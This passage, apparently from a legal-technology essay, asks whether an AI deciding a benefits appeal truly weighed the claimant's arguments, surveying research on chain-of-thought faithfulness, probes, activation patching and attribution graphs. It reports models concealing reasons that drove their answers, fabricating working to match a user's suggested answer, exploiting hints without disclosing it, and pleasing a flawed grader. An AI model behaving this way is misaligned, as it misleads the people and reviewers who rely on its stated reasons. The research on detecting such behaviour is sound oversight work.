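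By this measure, 49.7 per cent of outputs were unfaithful. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion. For example, a model might follow the flawed argument at first, then give its original answer without explaining the change, which the paper calls a silent correction. Qwen3-32B scored 73.3 per cent and gpt-oss-120b only 27.5 per cent.

Legal questions had the highest average score, at 70.2 per cent, compared with 28.1 for mathematics and 24.2 for programming. The legal score is less reassuring than it seems, because the inserted argument was always wrong and a model that followed it to a wrong answer counted as faithful. A tribunal would prefer a model that openly identified the flaw and then returned to its original reasoning and answer. As the definition is written, that model would fail, because the insertion had changed neither. The legal questions were also multiple-choice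 items from a general examination, with no parties or case file.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) combines insertion with the disclosure test. The researchers insert a reason for omitting an obvious answer into the model's thinking, then check whether the model discloses that reason. One such reason is that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have adopted his name. The inserted reasons affect what the models answer, but the models don't disclose them.

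An agency that rents its model can rarely run these tests, because commercial services generally don't let customers edit the chain. When Han and colleagues pasted the argument into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's opinion. Neither planting cues nor the next method requires editing the chain.

### Predicting the next decision from the reasons

If a decision states truly why Garrity lost, a reader should be able to say what would have happened had his file been a little different. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a measurement. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation. One task was to say whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted what the first model would say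 about a similar real person who differed in one or two respects. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removed:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the score is 0.10/0.30, or about a third.

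All 18 models scored above zero, from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, over 7,000 pairs of cases. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a related test with human readers as well as models, also with positive results. These results are the best evidence that a model's stated reasons are worth reading. This kind of test also avoids a weakness of planted cues, which measure nothing once they stop influencing the model.

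But between about 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the altered case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. A reader who accepted the stated principle would have predicted the wrong outcome. Explanations helped least in moral dilemmas, where they scored 6.0 per cent on average, compared with 42.8 per cent for diagnosing diabetes. A dispute over "good cause" might be closer to the moral dilemmas than to the diagnoses.

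Sampling noise accounts for some of the failures, since nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most common answer to every question could have scored only 77.8 per cent. The actual score was 35.6 per cent, so noise is not the main cause.

### Why the tests disagree

The same model can do well on one test of its written reasons and badly on another. In Young's experiment, gpt-oss-120b had the second-highest disclosure rate, at 84.9 per cent, but it scored second-lowest in RFEval. Both results can hold because the model usually mentioned a hint it had used, but when someone else inserted reasoning, it tended to abandon that reasoning without saying so. The disclosure rate is more useful for detecting improper influences, and the RFEval score is more useful for checking whether the written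 steps lead to the result.

Results for mathematics are similarly split. In Khanzadeh's experiment, changing the reasoning usually changed the answer, which suggests that the chain mattered. In RFEval, mathematics scored badly because models silently corrected the inserted mistakes. Han and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues also found opposite trends when they studied the Olmo 3 models at different stages of training. One team found that explanations seemed to become more useful for prediction as training went on, while the other found that chains became less consistent after an insertion. A single "faithfulness" score could not replace these results, and an agency that reports one should say which test produced it.

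All of these tests give better evidence when the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer. A model can name the capital of France in one step, so any reasoning it writes first may have no effect on the answer. Multiplying two long numbers is harder without writing down intermediate results, so the results it writes have to be roughly what it used.

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) studied this by training tiny models from scratch on sums such as $2\times 9-19$. Each example showed the sum, one intermediate step ($18-19$) and the result, in arithmetic that wraps round at 97. They then replaced the 18 with a random number. A model that reasons step by step should compute its result from the wrong number, while a model that skips the step should still get the original answer.

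When the written steps in the training examples were correct, the models relied on them. When enough of the steps were wrong, the models learned to skip them and calculate from the original sum. Skipping was harder with longer sums, and models trained on longer sums were less likely to do it. These models are far too limited to read Garrity's letter, but the result is consistent with the larger experiments.

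In Garrity's case, it suggests trusting the chain of thought more on some points than on others. Comparing 3 March 2025 with 17 March 2026 is easy, so a paragraph about the dates is weak evidence that writing it produced the answer. Adding up two years of wage entries to see whether he passed the limit is harder. A reviewer can measure how much each answer depends on the chain by switching it off. If the model gets the wage total right 95 per cent of the time with a chain and 40 per cent without one, it probably relies on the written sums. The chain could still omit something else that influenced the decision.

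### "We considered the printed date and reject it"

Suppose Garrity had sent the late notice without its envelope, and the decision dismissing his case read: "We considered the printed date and reject it, because it does not prove when the agency sent the notice." That sentence is plausible, but it contains several claims that need different tests.

| What would have to be true | Which test bears on it |
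|---|---|
| The printed date and the one-year rule reached the model | Trace both through the file |
| The date could affect the outcome | Remove it, then try stronger and weaker versions |
| Lack of proof of sending is what defeated it | Supply the proof and see whether he wins |
| Nothing unmentioned tipped the balance | Plant a cue, then look for it in the reasons |
| The model used the reasoning it wrote | Cut or alter that part of the chain and rerun |

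The third claim in the sentence matters most, and the envelope supplies the missing proof. In the invented removal test, Garrity won 138 of 200 runs without the postmark and lost 62. Suppose 50 of those 62 dismissals gave lack of proof as the reason. If lack of proof caused those losses, adding the postmark should turn most of the 50 into wins and bring his total to about 188, or 94 per cent. He actually won 140 runs with the postmark in the file, or 70 per cent. The stated reason fails the test because the 24-point gap exceeds the 9-point margin.

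A written reason that fails the test may be false or incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applied for public housing with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own, either of which disqualified it. Asked to explain the refusal, Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. That was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

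Arunkumar V tested 20 models on 420 denials under seven sets of rules, three of them for US public benefits. When a denial had several independent reasons, an explanation could cite a correct one and still leave the person denied after they fixed it. Checking whether the cited reason was correct identified these explanations no better than chance, but a strong model could identify them when asked whether acting on the explanation would reverse the denial. The most capable commercial models gave workable explanations for 92 to 99 per cent of these denials, and smaller ones did much worse. The models were explaining decisions made by fixed rules, so the results don't show how well a model explains its own decisions. The question put to the strong model would still help Garrity, who needs to know whether fixing the stated defect would change the result.

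A reviewer can separate the two possibilities by reading the 60 dismissals that remain after the envelope is in the file. If nearly all cite the same new ground, such as the mistaken claim that the year runs from the date the agency discovered the overpayment, the earlier reason was probably incomplete. If they cite a dozen unrelated grounds, the model is more likely to be generating reasons for dismissals that something else caused.

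### Training models to give faithful reasons

Developers could try to reduce this problem through training, but the measured gains so far are modest. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, improved disclosure a little and then stopped helping. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Young also cites a study in which training directly for consistency narrowed the gap between stated and actual reasoning.

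Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. Training on worked examples left MiMo-7B's RFEval score almost unchanged, at 59.3 per cent before and 60.1 after. Adding reinforcement learning lowered it to 46.3 per cent, and lowered Olmo-3-7B's score from 61.4 to 50.9. This is probably because the reward depended mainly on the final answer and its format, so the model was rewarded as much for a correction it left unstated as for one it acknowledged.

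Pres, Li, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose rewarding agreement across several outputs instead of grading each one separately. In one version, training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training objective, $\phi$ is a score for how well a group of outputs fit together, and $\lambda$ sets how much that score counts. The same approach covers training models to report their own internal workings. For an appeals system, $\phi$ could be high when the reason given on Garrity's file correctly predicts what happens after he adds the envelope.

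Training could achieve this by making the explanation fit the decision or by making the decision fit the explanation. The second might be better for claimants, since the model would learn to act on the grounds it publishes. But a model could consistently follow a bad rule, and Pres and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which consistency training made specially built test models more sycophantic.

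Training the chain of thought itself is also risky. A model rewarded for chains that graders like may learn to write chains that please them, and reviewers would lose their best evidence of what decided the case. OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought, and Anthropic (2025) said that it had continued not to train on them for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer could instead train the model only on its published decisions and check them against the untrained chain, though habits learned in writing the decisions may spread to the chain.

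If a program can settle an issue, such as Garrity's dates, one can avoid the problem by having the model translate the question into code. The code then computes the answer, so it is the actual reason for that answer. Young describes an earlier system of this kind, and LexGuard works on a similar principle.

### Whether models deserve credit for explaining decisions

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers confuse three things a model may achieve: predicting a decision, producing a sensible rationale for it, and explaining it by identifying what generated it. Accurate predictions and convincing rationales are not enough to show that a model has explained a decision. To show that, a researcher should state exactly what the account is meant to explain and rule out weaker systems that would pass the same test, such as one that predicts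 the decision well and then writes a plausible rationale for it.

Wang's argument is about models that explain people's choices, which people also rationalise, but it applies at least as well to a model that explains its own decision. A model that had the outcome and the file but took no part in the decision could have written the sentence rejecting Garrity's printed date.

The best reply comes from Mayne and colleagues, who ran almost exactly the comparison Wang asks for. They replaced each model's explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer to the same case but had no access to how the original model had reached it. In all five families of models, the original explanations helped predictors more, even when the other model was stronger. So the explanations do seem to contain something that another model can't supply from the case and the answer alone.

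The advantage was small, however. It was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, where a model's own explanations scored 35.9 per cent and an outsider's scored 31.7. Across the five families, outsiders' explanations achieved between 88 and 95 per cent of the score of the model's own. Any capable model that knows the case and the outcome can therefore provide most of what makes these explanations useful. Mayne and colleagues measured averages over simple classifications, and warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

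Wang's position therefore seems right for a single decision, even though the reply is right about models in general. A reviewer could repeat the comparison on Garrity's file by giving the dismissal to an unrelated model and asking it to write reasons. The reviewer would then check which set of reasons better predicts what happens when Garrity adds the envelope or a payslip. If the unrelated model's reasons predict this as well as the reasons Garrity received, the reasons he received are no evidence that anyone weighed his argument.

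## Looking for an argument's effect inside the model

An unrelated model given the same file and result can write reasons as good as the ones Garrity received, but it cannot supply the numbers that the deciding model computed in reaching that result. If the agency kept the model, the exact context and every token of the chain of thought, an engineer can run the same text through the same network and recover those numbers, apart from small rounding differences.

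Most earlier tests measure a model's behavior over hundreds of runs, but Garrity received one decision. Evidence from inside the model might show what happened in that run, including whether the printed date affected the verdict because it made the notice late or only because it added a few tokens to the file. Researchers developed the methods for this mainly to study how models recall facts or do arithmetic, and some provide much stronger evidence than others.

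### Attention weights

Attention is the easiest part of the network to display. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head mixes information from earlier positions in its own proportions. What a head adds at position $i$ depends on

$$\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the information the head takes from position $j$ and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. An engineer can print the weights as a coloured map of Garrity's letter. If "17 March 2026" glows brightly at the moment before the verdict, it is tempting to conclude that the date mattered.

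This is weak evidence, because the head multiplies each weight by a vector. If that vector contributes almost nothing, even a large weight has little effect, and later layers can cancel whatever the head adds. The map can also show little weight on words that matter. After a few layers, the vector at a full stop may carry the content of the whole sentence before it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found several cases in which a model stored important information on punctuation and line breaks. The date could therefore decide the appeal even if the head that passed it on put all its weight on a full stop.

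Even an accurate map doesn't show why a head attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attention weights show that the model attended to "Sally" but not how it picked out that word. Kamath and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of recognisable features, one at each position, and found that part of the score came from a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed this feature's contribution in a selected group of heads, the model produced generic aunts' names instead. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also try to explain why each head attends where it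 does, one prompt at a time. In Garrity's case, it would be useful to find that a head attended to the printed date because a feature for the one-year limit was active at the position it was attending from.

### Probes and prejudgment

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read one fact from a model's internal values. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to find out whether models had settled on an answer before they wrote any reasoning. They gave five small models four sets of two-way questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and recorded the vector at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged the vectors that came before a "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

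$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probe scores a new question by how closely its vector points in the direction $w$. The AUC measures the probe's success as the chance that it scores a random "yes" question higher than a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

On three of the four sets, the AUC was between 0.81 and 1.00. On the fourth, logical deduction, it was 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most on that set. Cox and colleagues then added a multiple of $w$ to the model's internal values while it wrote. This changed the answer more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. In one example, the model justified its new answer by stating that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But they applied the push at every token, including the answer itself, so part of the effect may not have come through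 the reasoning. The push also had little effect on the only model in the study trained to reason at length.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a different pattern in school mathematics. Two small models were stopped after each step of their reasoning on 200 problems and asked for the answer. They worked towards it as they wrote rather than settling it early. The two results are compatible, because models may settle easy questions, such as Garrity's dates, at once and harder ones as they reason.

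Prejudgment means having a fixed view before one side has been heard, so a model that settles its answer before writing its reasons has not thereby prejudged the case. Cox and colleagues read the model's activations after it had processed the whole question, and a judge who has studied both sides' papers may properly have a view before writing the decision. A reviewer can test for prejudgment by placing the probe at the last token before Garrity's letter begins. Attention draws only on earlier positions, so nothing in his letter can have affected the reading.

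A reading of "dismissed" at that point would not prove unfairness either, because the model has processed only the agency's account and most such appeals may fail. It matters more whether a good letter can overcome the early leaning. To test this, a reviewer could run several hundred other appeals twice, once with a sound letter and once with a defective one. The early reading will be identical in both runs, because the letters come later. If sound letters win often when the early reading is neutral but almost never when it strongly favours dismissal, the model is in effect not responding to some claimants' arguments. The paired runs would show this without any probe, but the probe would help explain it and could identify the appeals most at risk.

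A probe can also find information that the model does not use. Ye and colleagues trained probes on a model doing a bracket-matching task to read how deeply the brackets were nested at each step. The probes were right 82 per cent of the time, but the model got every task wrong. So if a probe could read "the notice was late" from the model's internal values in Garrity's case, that would show that the information was available, but not whether it affected the verdict.

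### Swapping values between two runs

Activation patching changes one of a model's internal values and measures the effect on its output. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) describes the procedure for a model that judges whether a document is relevant to a query. The researcher runs a prompt to which the model answers "yes" and saves the model's internal values, then alters the prompt so that the answer is no longer "yes". The researcher then runs the altered prompt again, replacing one internal value with the saved one. If the answer returns to "yes", it depended on information in that value.

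Patching argument B requires a second file in which the argument fails and almost everything else stays the same. Changing the printed date from 17 March 2026 to 17 February makes the notice timely, because the date then falls within a year of the last payment. Garrity still claims in the letter that the notice was late, but the claim is now wrong. The postmark has to come out of both files, because Garrity would win the appeal with it in either. Any agency record that gives the date of issue must change to match. The edited date should also have as many tokens as the original, so that every position lines up across the two files.

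Two more versions will be useful later:

| Version of the file | Printed date | Last payment | Was the notice late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 17 March 2026 | 3 March 2025 | Yes |
| Defective, by the printed date | 17 February 2026 | 3 March 2025 | No |
| Defective, by the payment date | 17 March 2026 | 3 April 2025 | No |
| Sound, with a different month | 17 April 2026 | 3 March 2025 | Yes |

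The reviewer then measures $D$, the model's score for "allowed" minus its score for "dismissed" just before it writes its verdict. The reviewer runs the model on the sound file and the February file, saves the internal values from each run, and compares the two values of $D$. If they are the same, there is no effect to trace. The model may not have used the date, or it may have relied on Garrity's statement that the notice was late instead of checking the date. The reviewer can find out which by making further changes to the file.

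If $D$ is clearly higher for the sound file, the reviewer runs the February file again with one value from the sound run in place, and calculates how much of the difference comes back:

$$E=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{defective}}}{D_{\text{sound}}-D_{\text{defective}}}$$

An $E$ of 0 means the swap had no effect, and an $E$ of 1 means it restored the sound argument's whole advantage. The reviewer repeats the swap at many positions and layers to map its effect.

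The map is uninformative at both ends, where $E$ must be 1. Swapping the date everywhere it appears, before the first layer, is the same as editing the text, and swapping the final vector in the last layer replaces the finished verdict. Between these ends, $E$ might be high at the date in the early layers, then at the end of the sentence about the one-year limit, and then at the end of the file, which would show a route from the argument to the verdict.

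Finding where an argument affects the verdict does not show what information the model carries there, so the reviewer needs the other two versions. Suppose a swap at some middle position rescues the February file. If that position carries only the printed month, the same swap will do nothing for the file with the later payment date, where the printed month was already March. If it carries the fact that the notice was late, the swap should rescue both files. A value from the version dated 17 April should also rescue the February file about as well as one from the version dated 17 March, since both notices were late. Together, these results would show one internal value responding to different facts with the same legal consequence and changing the verdict accordingly. No other method comes as close to showing that an argument's content mattered in the way the law requires.

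The reviewer should also do the reverse, putting values from the February run into the sound one, because a value can be enough to restore the effect without being necessary for it.

The chain of thought makes this harder. If the model writes freely after a swap, it will write a different chain each time, and the reviewer is again measuring an average over many possible runs. Keeping Garrity's recorded chain in place avoids that, but then the swap can affect the verdict only in ways that don't require the chain to change. As a compromise, the reviewer can keep the recorded text and measure how much each swap changes the probability of each token in it. This might show, for example, that the date made a sentence about timing more likely at one point, but that the model wrote about the missing payslip instead. That would be evidence about Garrity's own run, which a count of wins cannot provide.

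Patching would also be a lot of work. A 5,000-token file run through a 40-layer model has 200,000 places to patch, so the reviewer would start with whole sentences and blocks of layers.

The result depends on choices that someone with an interest in the outcome could exploit. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that patching results vary with how researchers corrupt the input and what they measure, and that a component can affect the output without being where the model's ability is located. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which uses patching to study how models reconcile conflicting cues about what a computer program means, repeats a similar warning from earlier work that patching shows a causal contribution under one set-up but does not explain the whole algorithm. Both parties should therefore agree on the edited dates and the measure before anyone runs the test.

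### Tracing influence through features

Patching works best when the reviewer already suspects what to change and where to look. Attribution graphs can suggest where to look. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built them for Claude 3.5 Haiku in four steps:

1. They trained a substitute for part of the network. A single unit in the original takes part in many unrelated computations, while the substitute's 30 million units, called features, more often match one recognisable idea, such as Texas.
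2. They ran one prompt and calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the next token.
3. They discarded the weak connections, labelled the remaining features and grouped similar ones.
4. They suppressed a group of features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

In their simplest example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did work out the state on the way to the capital, though its answer alone would not have shown this.

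Another example is more relevant to hearings. The researchers gave the model a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, by 5. They told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had divided the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other answers, the written working led to those instead. With an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

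Garrity's file also contains a suggested answer, the agency's original decision that he must repay. Suppose the chain of thought states that the year runs from the day the agency discovered the overpayment, which would make the notice timely. The model may have misread the rule, or it may have worked backwards from the agency's conclusion to a date that supports it. Only the second would mean that Garrity didn't get an open-minded hearing on the point. The sentence would be the same in both cases, but a graph might show whether it depended on the wording of the rule or on the agency's conclusion.

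The cosine example suited the method, though, because the researchers had a clear guess about what they would find and the prompt was only a few lines long. Even so, the graph did not show why the model attended to the suggested answer, because it treated the attention weights as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also say that failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that there was none. Likewise, if Garrity's date does not appear in the graph, the model may have ignored it, or the graph may have missed it.

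Features may also respond more to words than to ideas. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that seemed to mark reasoning in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45 and 90 per cent of them activated when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. A feature labelled "notice out of time" might respond to the phrase "too late" in Garrity's letter, whatever the dates. The February file would reveal this, because his letter makes the same claim there.

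### Learning which parts matter

Checking one component at a time takes a separate run for each, and misses components that matter only in combination. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of components instead. At each step, their software picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-ranked components unchanged, and replaces the others with values from a contrasting input. It then adjusts the ranking so that the components it keeps better preserve the original answer. After enough steps, the most important components should be at the top.

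The method leads a public benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The score measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains as the software keeps more of the components. It would be about 1 if the selected components matched the whole model's preference at every size. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components often produced a much stronger preference than the whole model did, presumably because the ranking put components that reduced that preference near the bottom. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add a second measure, which checks only whether the right answer stays ahead. On that measure, their method came first or close behind an older one, depending on the type of component.

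In an appeal, a reviewer may need to look for the components that opposed the verdict. Garrity lost, and if his date had any effect in that run, it pushed against the result. A ranking that explains the dismissal as efficiently as possible could leave out the only part of the network where his argument had an effect. The reviewer would instead have to train a ranking to explain the difference the date makes, using pairs of files like those in the table.

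The ranking also describes a whole collection of examples, and Arora and colleagues suggest rankings for individual examples as future work. With a few hundred paired appeals about late notices, a reviewer could learn which components usually carry information about lateness in this model and then patch those components in Garrity's file. That would make the search much shorter but miss any route the model used only for his file.

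### Training a model to predict its own tests

Another approach is to train a model to predict the results of experiments, so that they don't have to be run on each new file. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether the hint would change the original model's answer, and to what. They trained another copy to predict the results of activation patching on simple factual sentences. The table shows how often each predictor got the whole result right.

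| Predictor | Effect of the hint | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The bottom row is another reason not to rely on a model's own account of what influenced it. The gap between the first two rows suggests that a copy of a model has some advantage in describing the original. On another task in the same paper, a 70-billion-parameter model explained a smaller model's features less well than a copy of the smaller model did. Li and colleagues connect this to how similar the explaining model's internal values are to those of the model it explains.

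A reviewer could train a copy of the tribunal's model on other appeals and ask it what would happen if the printed date were missing from Garrity's, but deleting the date and counting the wins would give the answer directly. The trained copy would be more useful for screening, such as finding the ten passages in a long file that most deserve a removal test. Even on short questions with one-line hints, such a predictor was wrong about one time in six, and a hint that names the answer is much simpler than an argument that depends on a rule and two dates. Li and colleagues say people should always check such predictions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

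### The nearest work on legal texts

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes a model's internal values to test whether a party's argument affected a decision, in a legal dispute or any other. The closest work is Zhang and Ashley's *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), which studied 26 factors that legal experts use to compare American trade-secret cases, such as whether the secret's owner took any security measures. Language models wrote and labelled about 7,000 passages of two to four sentences, each expressing one of the factors. Probes on three small models then identified every factor almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.998.

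A classifier that only counted words and pairs of words was also nearly perfect. The probes may therefore have been detecting vocabulary, and Zhang and Ashley say that their result does not separate a factor from the wording that expresses it. They also looked for the single feature that best identified each factor. In the smallest model, the same feature was best for both information that someone could obtain by taking a product apart and information that the defendant actually obtained that way. A court would want to distinguish these factors, because the first concerns how well hidden the secret was and the second concerns what the defendant did.

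No model in the study decided a case. Zhang and Ashley did not suppress or amplify any feature to see whether an output depended on it, but they propose doing so next. They also suggest using passages that change the legal facts while keeping the wording similar, as the February file does for Garrity.

### What could hide an effect

A missing effect is harder to interpret than a visible one, because networks often have several routes to the same output. Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3 to 10 per cent of all attention heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally". When they also held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to a word, a head in a later layer starts attending to it. A reviewer who blocks one head and sees no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the argument had no effect.

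Several routes can also contribute to the same answer without replacing one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to please a flawed grader, partly by putting chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph of the model's computation, features for the grader's biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and most of the influence came through ordinary cooking features. Yet steering the model against the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". Someone who looked only at the sizes of the graph's arrows would have underestimated those features. Reviewers should therefore rely more on the effects of interventions than on the appearance of a graph, and should test groups of components as well as single ones.

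Researchers also have no agreed unit inside the model that corresponds to a legal argument. Argument B depends on the printed date, the payment date, the one-year rule and Garrity's claim that the notice was late. The model may represent these with dozens of features spread over many positions, and may use some of the same features to represent the agency's case. For a removal test, a lawyer can decide which sentences belong together. A reviewer looking inside the model must instead decide which features belong together. No lawyer can check that grouping by reading it, and a different grouping may give a different result.

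Size is another problem. Most of the quantitative experiments in this section used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer and inputs of a few sentences. In a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other groups report that several teams have reproduced attribution graphs, but mostly on small models. In many graphs, the features miss too much of the model's computation for anyone to trace the important steps. A benefits file of several thousand tokens, followed by a long chain of thought, would be much harder to trace. The researchers also point out that a graph shows how a model handled one prompt, not a general algorithm. That is a drawback for most research, but not for Garrity's question, which is about one prompt.

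Finally, all these methods need access to the model's weights or internal activations. Anthropic's researchers could study Claude because their company owns it, but an agency that rents its model would need the developer's help.

### Which standards internal evidence can reach

A copy of the context is enough to show whether the weakest standard, presence, is met, without looking inside the model. Internal evidence can establish influence. If replacing the printed date's internal values with those from the February file lowers Garrity's score, the date was affecting the score in that run. Finding no effect is much weaker evidence, for the reasons just given, so neither an agency nor a claimant should be able to win by producing a map that shows none.

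Evidence from inside the model can partly establish whether it responds to an argument. The four versions of Garrity's file could show that the verdict depended on whether the notice was late, whatever made it late. People would still have to decide which version of the argument was better, since nothing inside the network marks the correct reading of the one-year rule. They would also need the ordinary tests with changed files, to find an effect worth tracing and to check that changes in wording or order don't produce an equally large effect. Internal evidence is most useful when those tests leave two explanations open, such as that the model misread the rule or that it copied the agency's conclusion.

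Whether a model understands an argument depends on what one thinks understanding requires. Pasquale would not accept any pattern of activations as an appreciation of Garrity's situation. A functionalist could learn more from a model's activations, because the Dallas experiment shows that researchers can sometimes tell whether a model reached an answer through the relevant intermediate fact. Finding a similar intermediate step in a case about a late notice would count against the claim that the model was only imitating the typical wording of a dismissal. Researchers have shown such a step for state capitals but not yet for an appeal.

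## How much proof to require of machines and of people

Courts ask for far less evidence about how people decide, and American courts usually forbid anyone to seek it. The rule comes from the same dispute over the Kansas City stockyards as Hughes's sentence that "the one who decides must hear". At one trial in that dispute, the judges let the market agencies question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned about this. It compared him to a judge, for whom such questioning would be "destructive of judicial responsibility".

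The two rulings are only just compatible. In 1936 the Court let the agencies try to prove that the Secretary had not heard or read their case. In 1941 it stopped them from asking how he had reasoned about it, although asking is the usual way to find out whether someone has read a document. Instead, it assumed that cabinet officers, like judges, were "men of conscience and intellectual discipline" who could judge a case fairly, even though this Secretary had attacked one of its earlier rulings in a letter to the *New York Times*. Since *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a party has needed strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour to question officials who made formal findings.

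Justice Roberts, dissenting in 1941, pointed out that the agencies had added evidence that market conditions had changed since 1933, yet the examiner in the new proceeding kept the old rates exactly and kept every cost finding but one identical to the fourth decimal place. His observation resembles a removal test in reverse, because it concerns evidence added rather than removed. The majority accepted that the Secretary had weighed the new evidence and thought it made no difference. That may be true, but an official who had ignored the evidence would have produced the same figures, and nobody could repeat the Secretary's decision with stronger evidence to find out which had happened.

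The German Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) also presumes that judges noted and considered the submissions they received, unless special circumstances clearly show otherwise. In *2 BvR 1818/23* (2026), a carmaker overcame the presumption. It had lost a diesel emissions case that depended on whether the car's exhaust system could switch back from its less effective cleaning mode without an engine restart. The transport authority thought it could not. The carmaker explained in detail why it could, but the Munich appeal court adopted the authority's account and called it undisputed. When the carmaker complained, the Munich judges deleted the word "undisputed" and replied that they had noted the argument but agreed with the authority.

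The BVerfG set the judgment aside. The judges' silence on such a central point suggested that they had not properly considered it. Their later assurance did not fix this, because they still had not addressed the carmaker's account or explained why it did not undermine the authority's. A court can sometimes cure an omission by answering a legal argument afterwards, but this omission concerned a disputed fact. The ruling matters for AI because a model can write a missing paragraph in seconds. If Garrity complained that his dismissal ignored the postmark, the agency could generate a fluent rejection of that point without anyone reconsidering the result.

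The Strasbourg court relies more on what a reader can infer from the judgment than on a stated presumption. The European Court of Human Rights' *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal* explains that reasons protect people from arbitrary decisions by letting them understand the result and showing that the court heard them. How much a court must write depends on the case and on the proceedings as a whole. According to *Reasoned decision*, from the Estonian human rights guide Inimõiguste giid, a court must consider in its decision any argument that could determine the outcome.

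*Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994) resembles Garrity's appeal. As Inimõiguste giid recounts, a landlord sued over machines that a tenant had installed. The tenant replied that the machines had been there for almost 28 years and that the time limit for suing was 15. The Spanish court found for the landlord without mentioning the time limit. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6 because it could not tell whether the Spanish court had overlooked the point or meant to reject it. It did not have to decide whether the tenant was right. If a human official had dismissed Garrity's appeal without mentioning either of his dates, Garrity would have a good case on the same ground.

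### How well people report their own reasons

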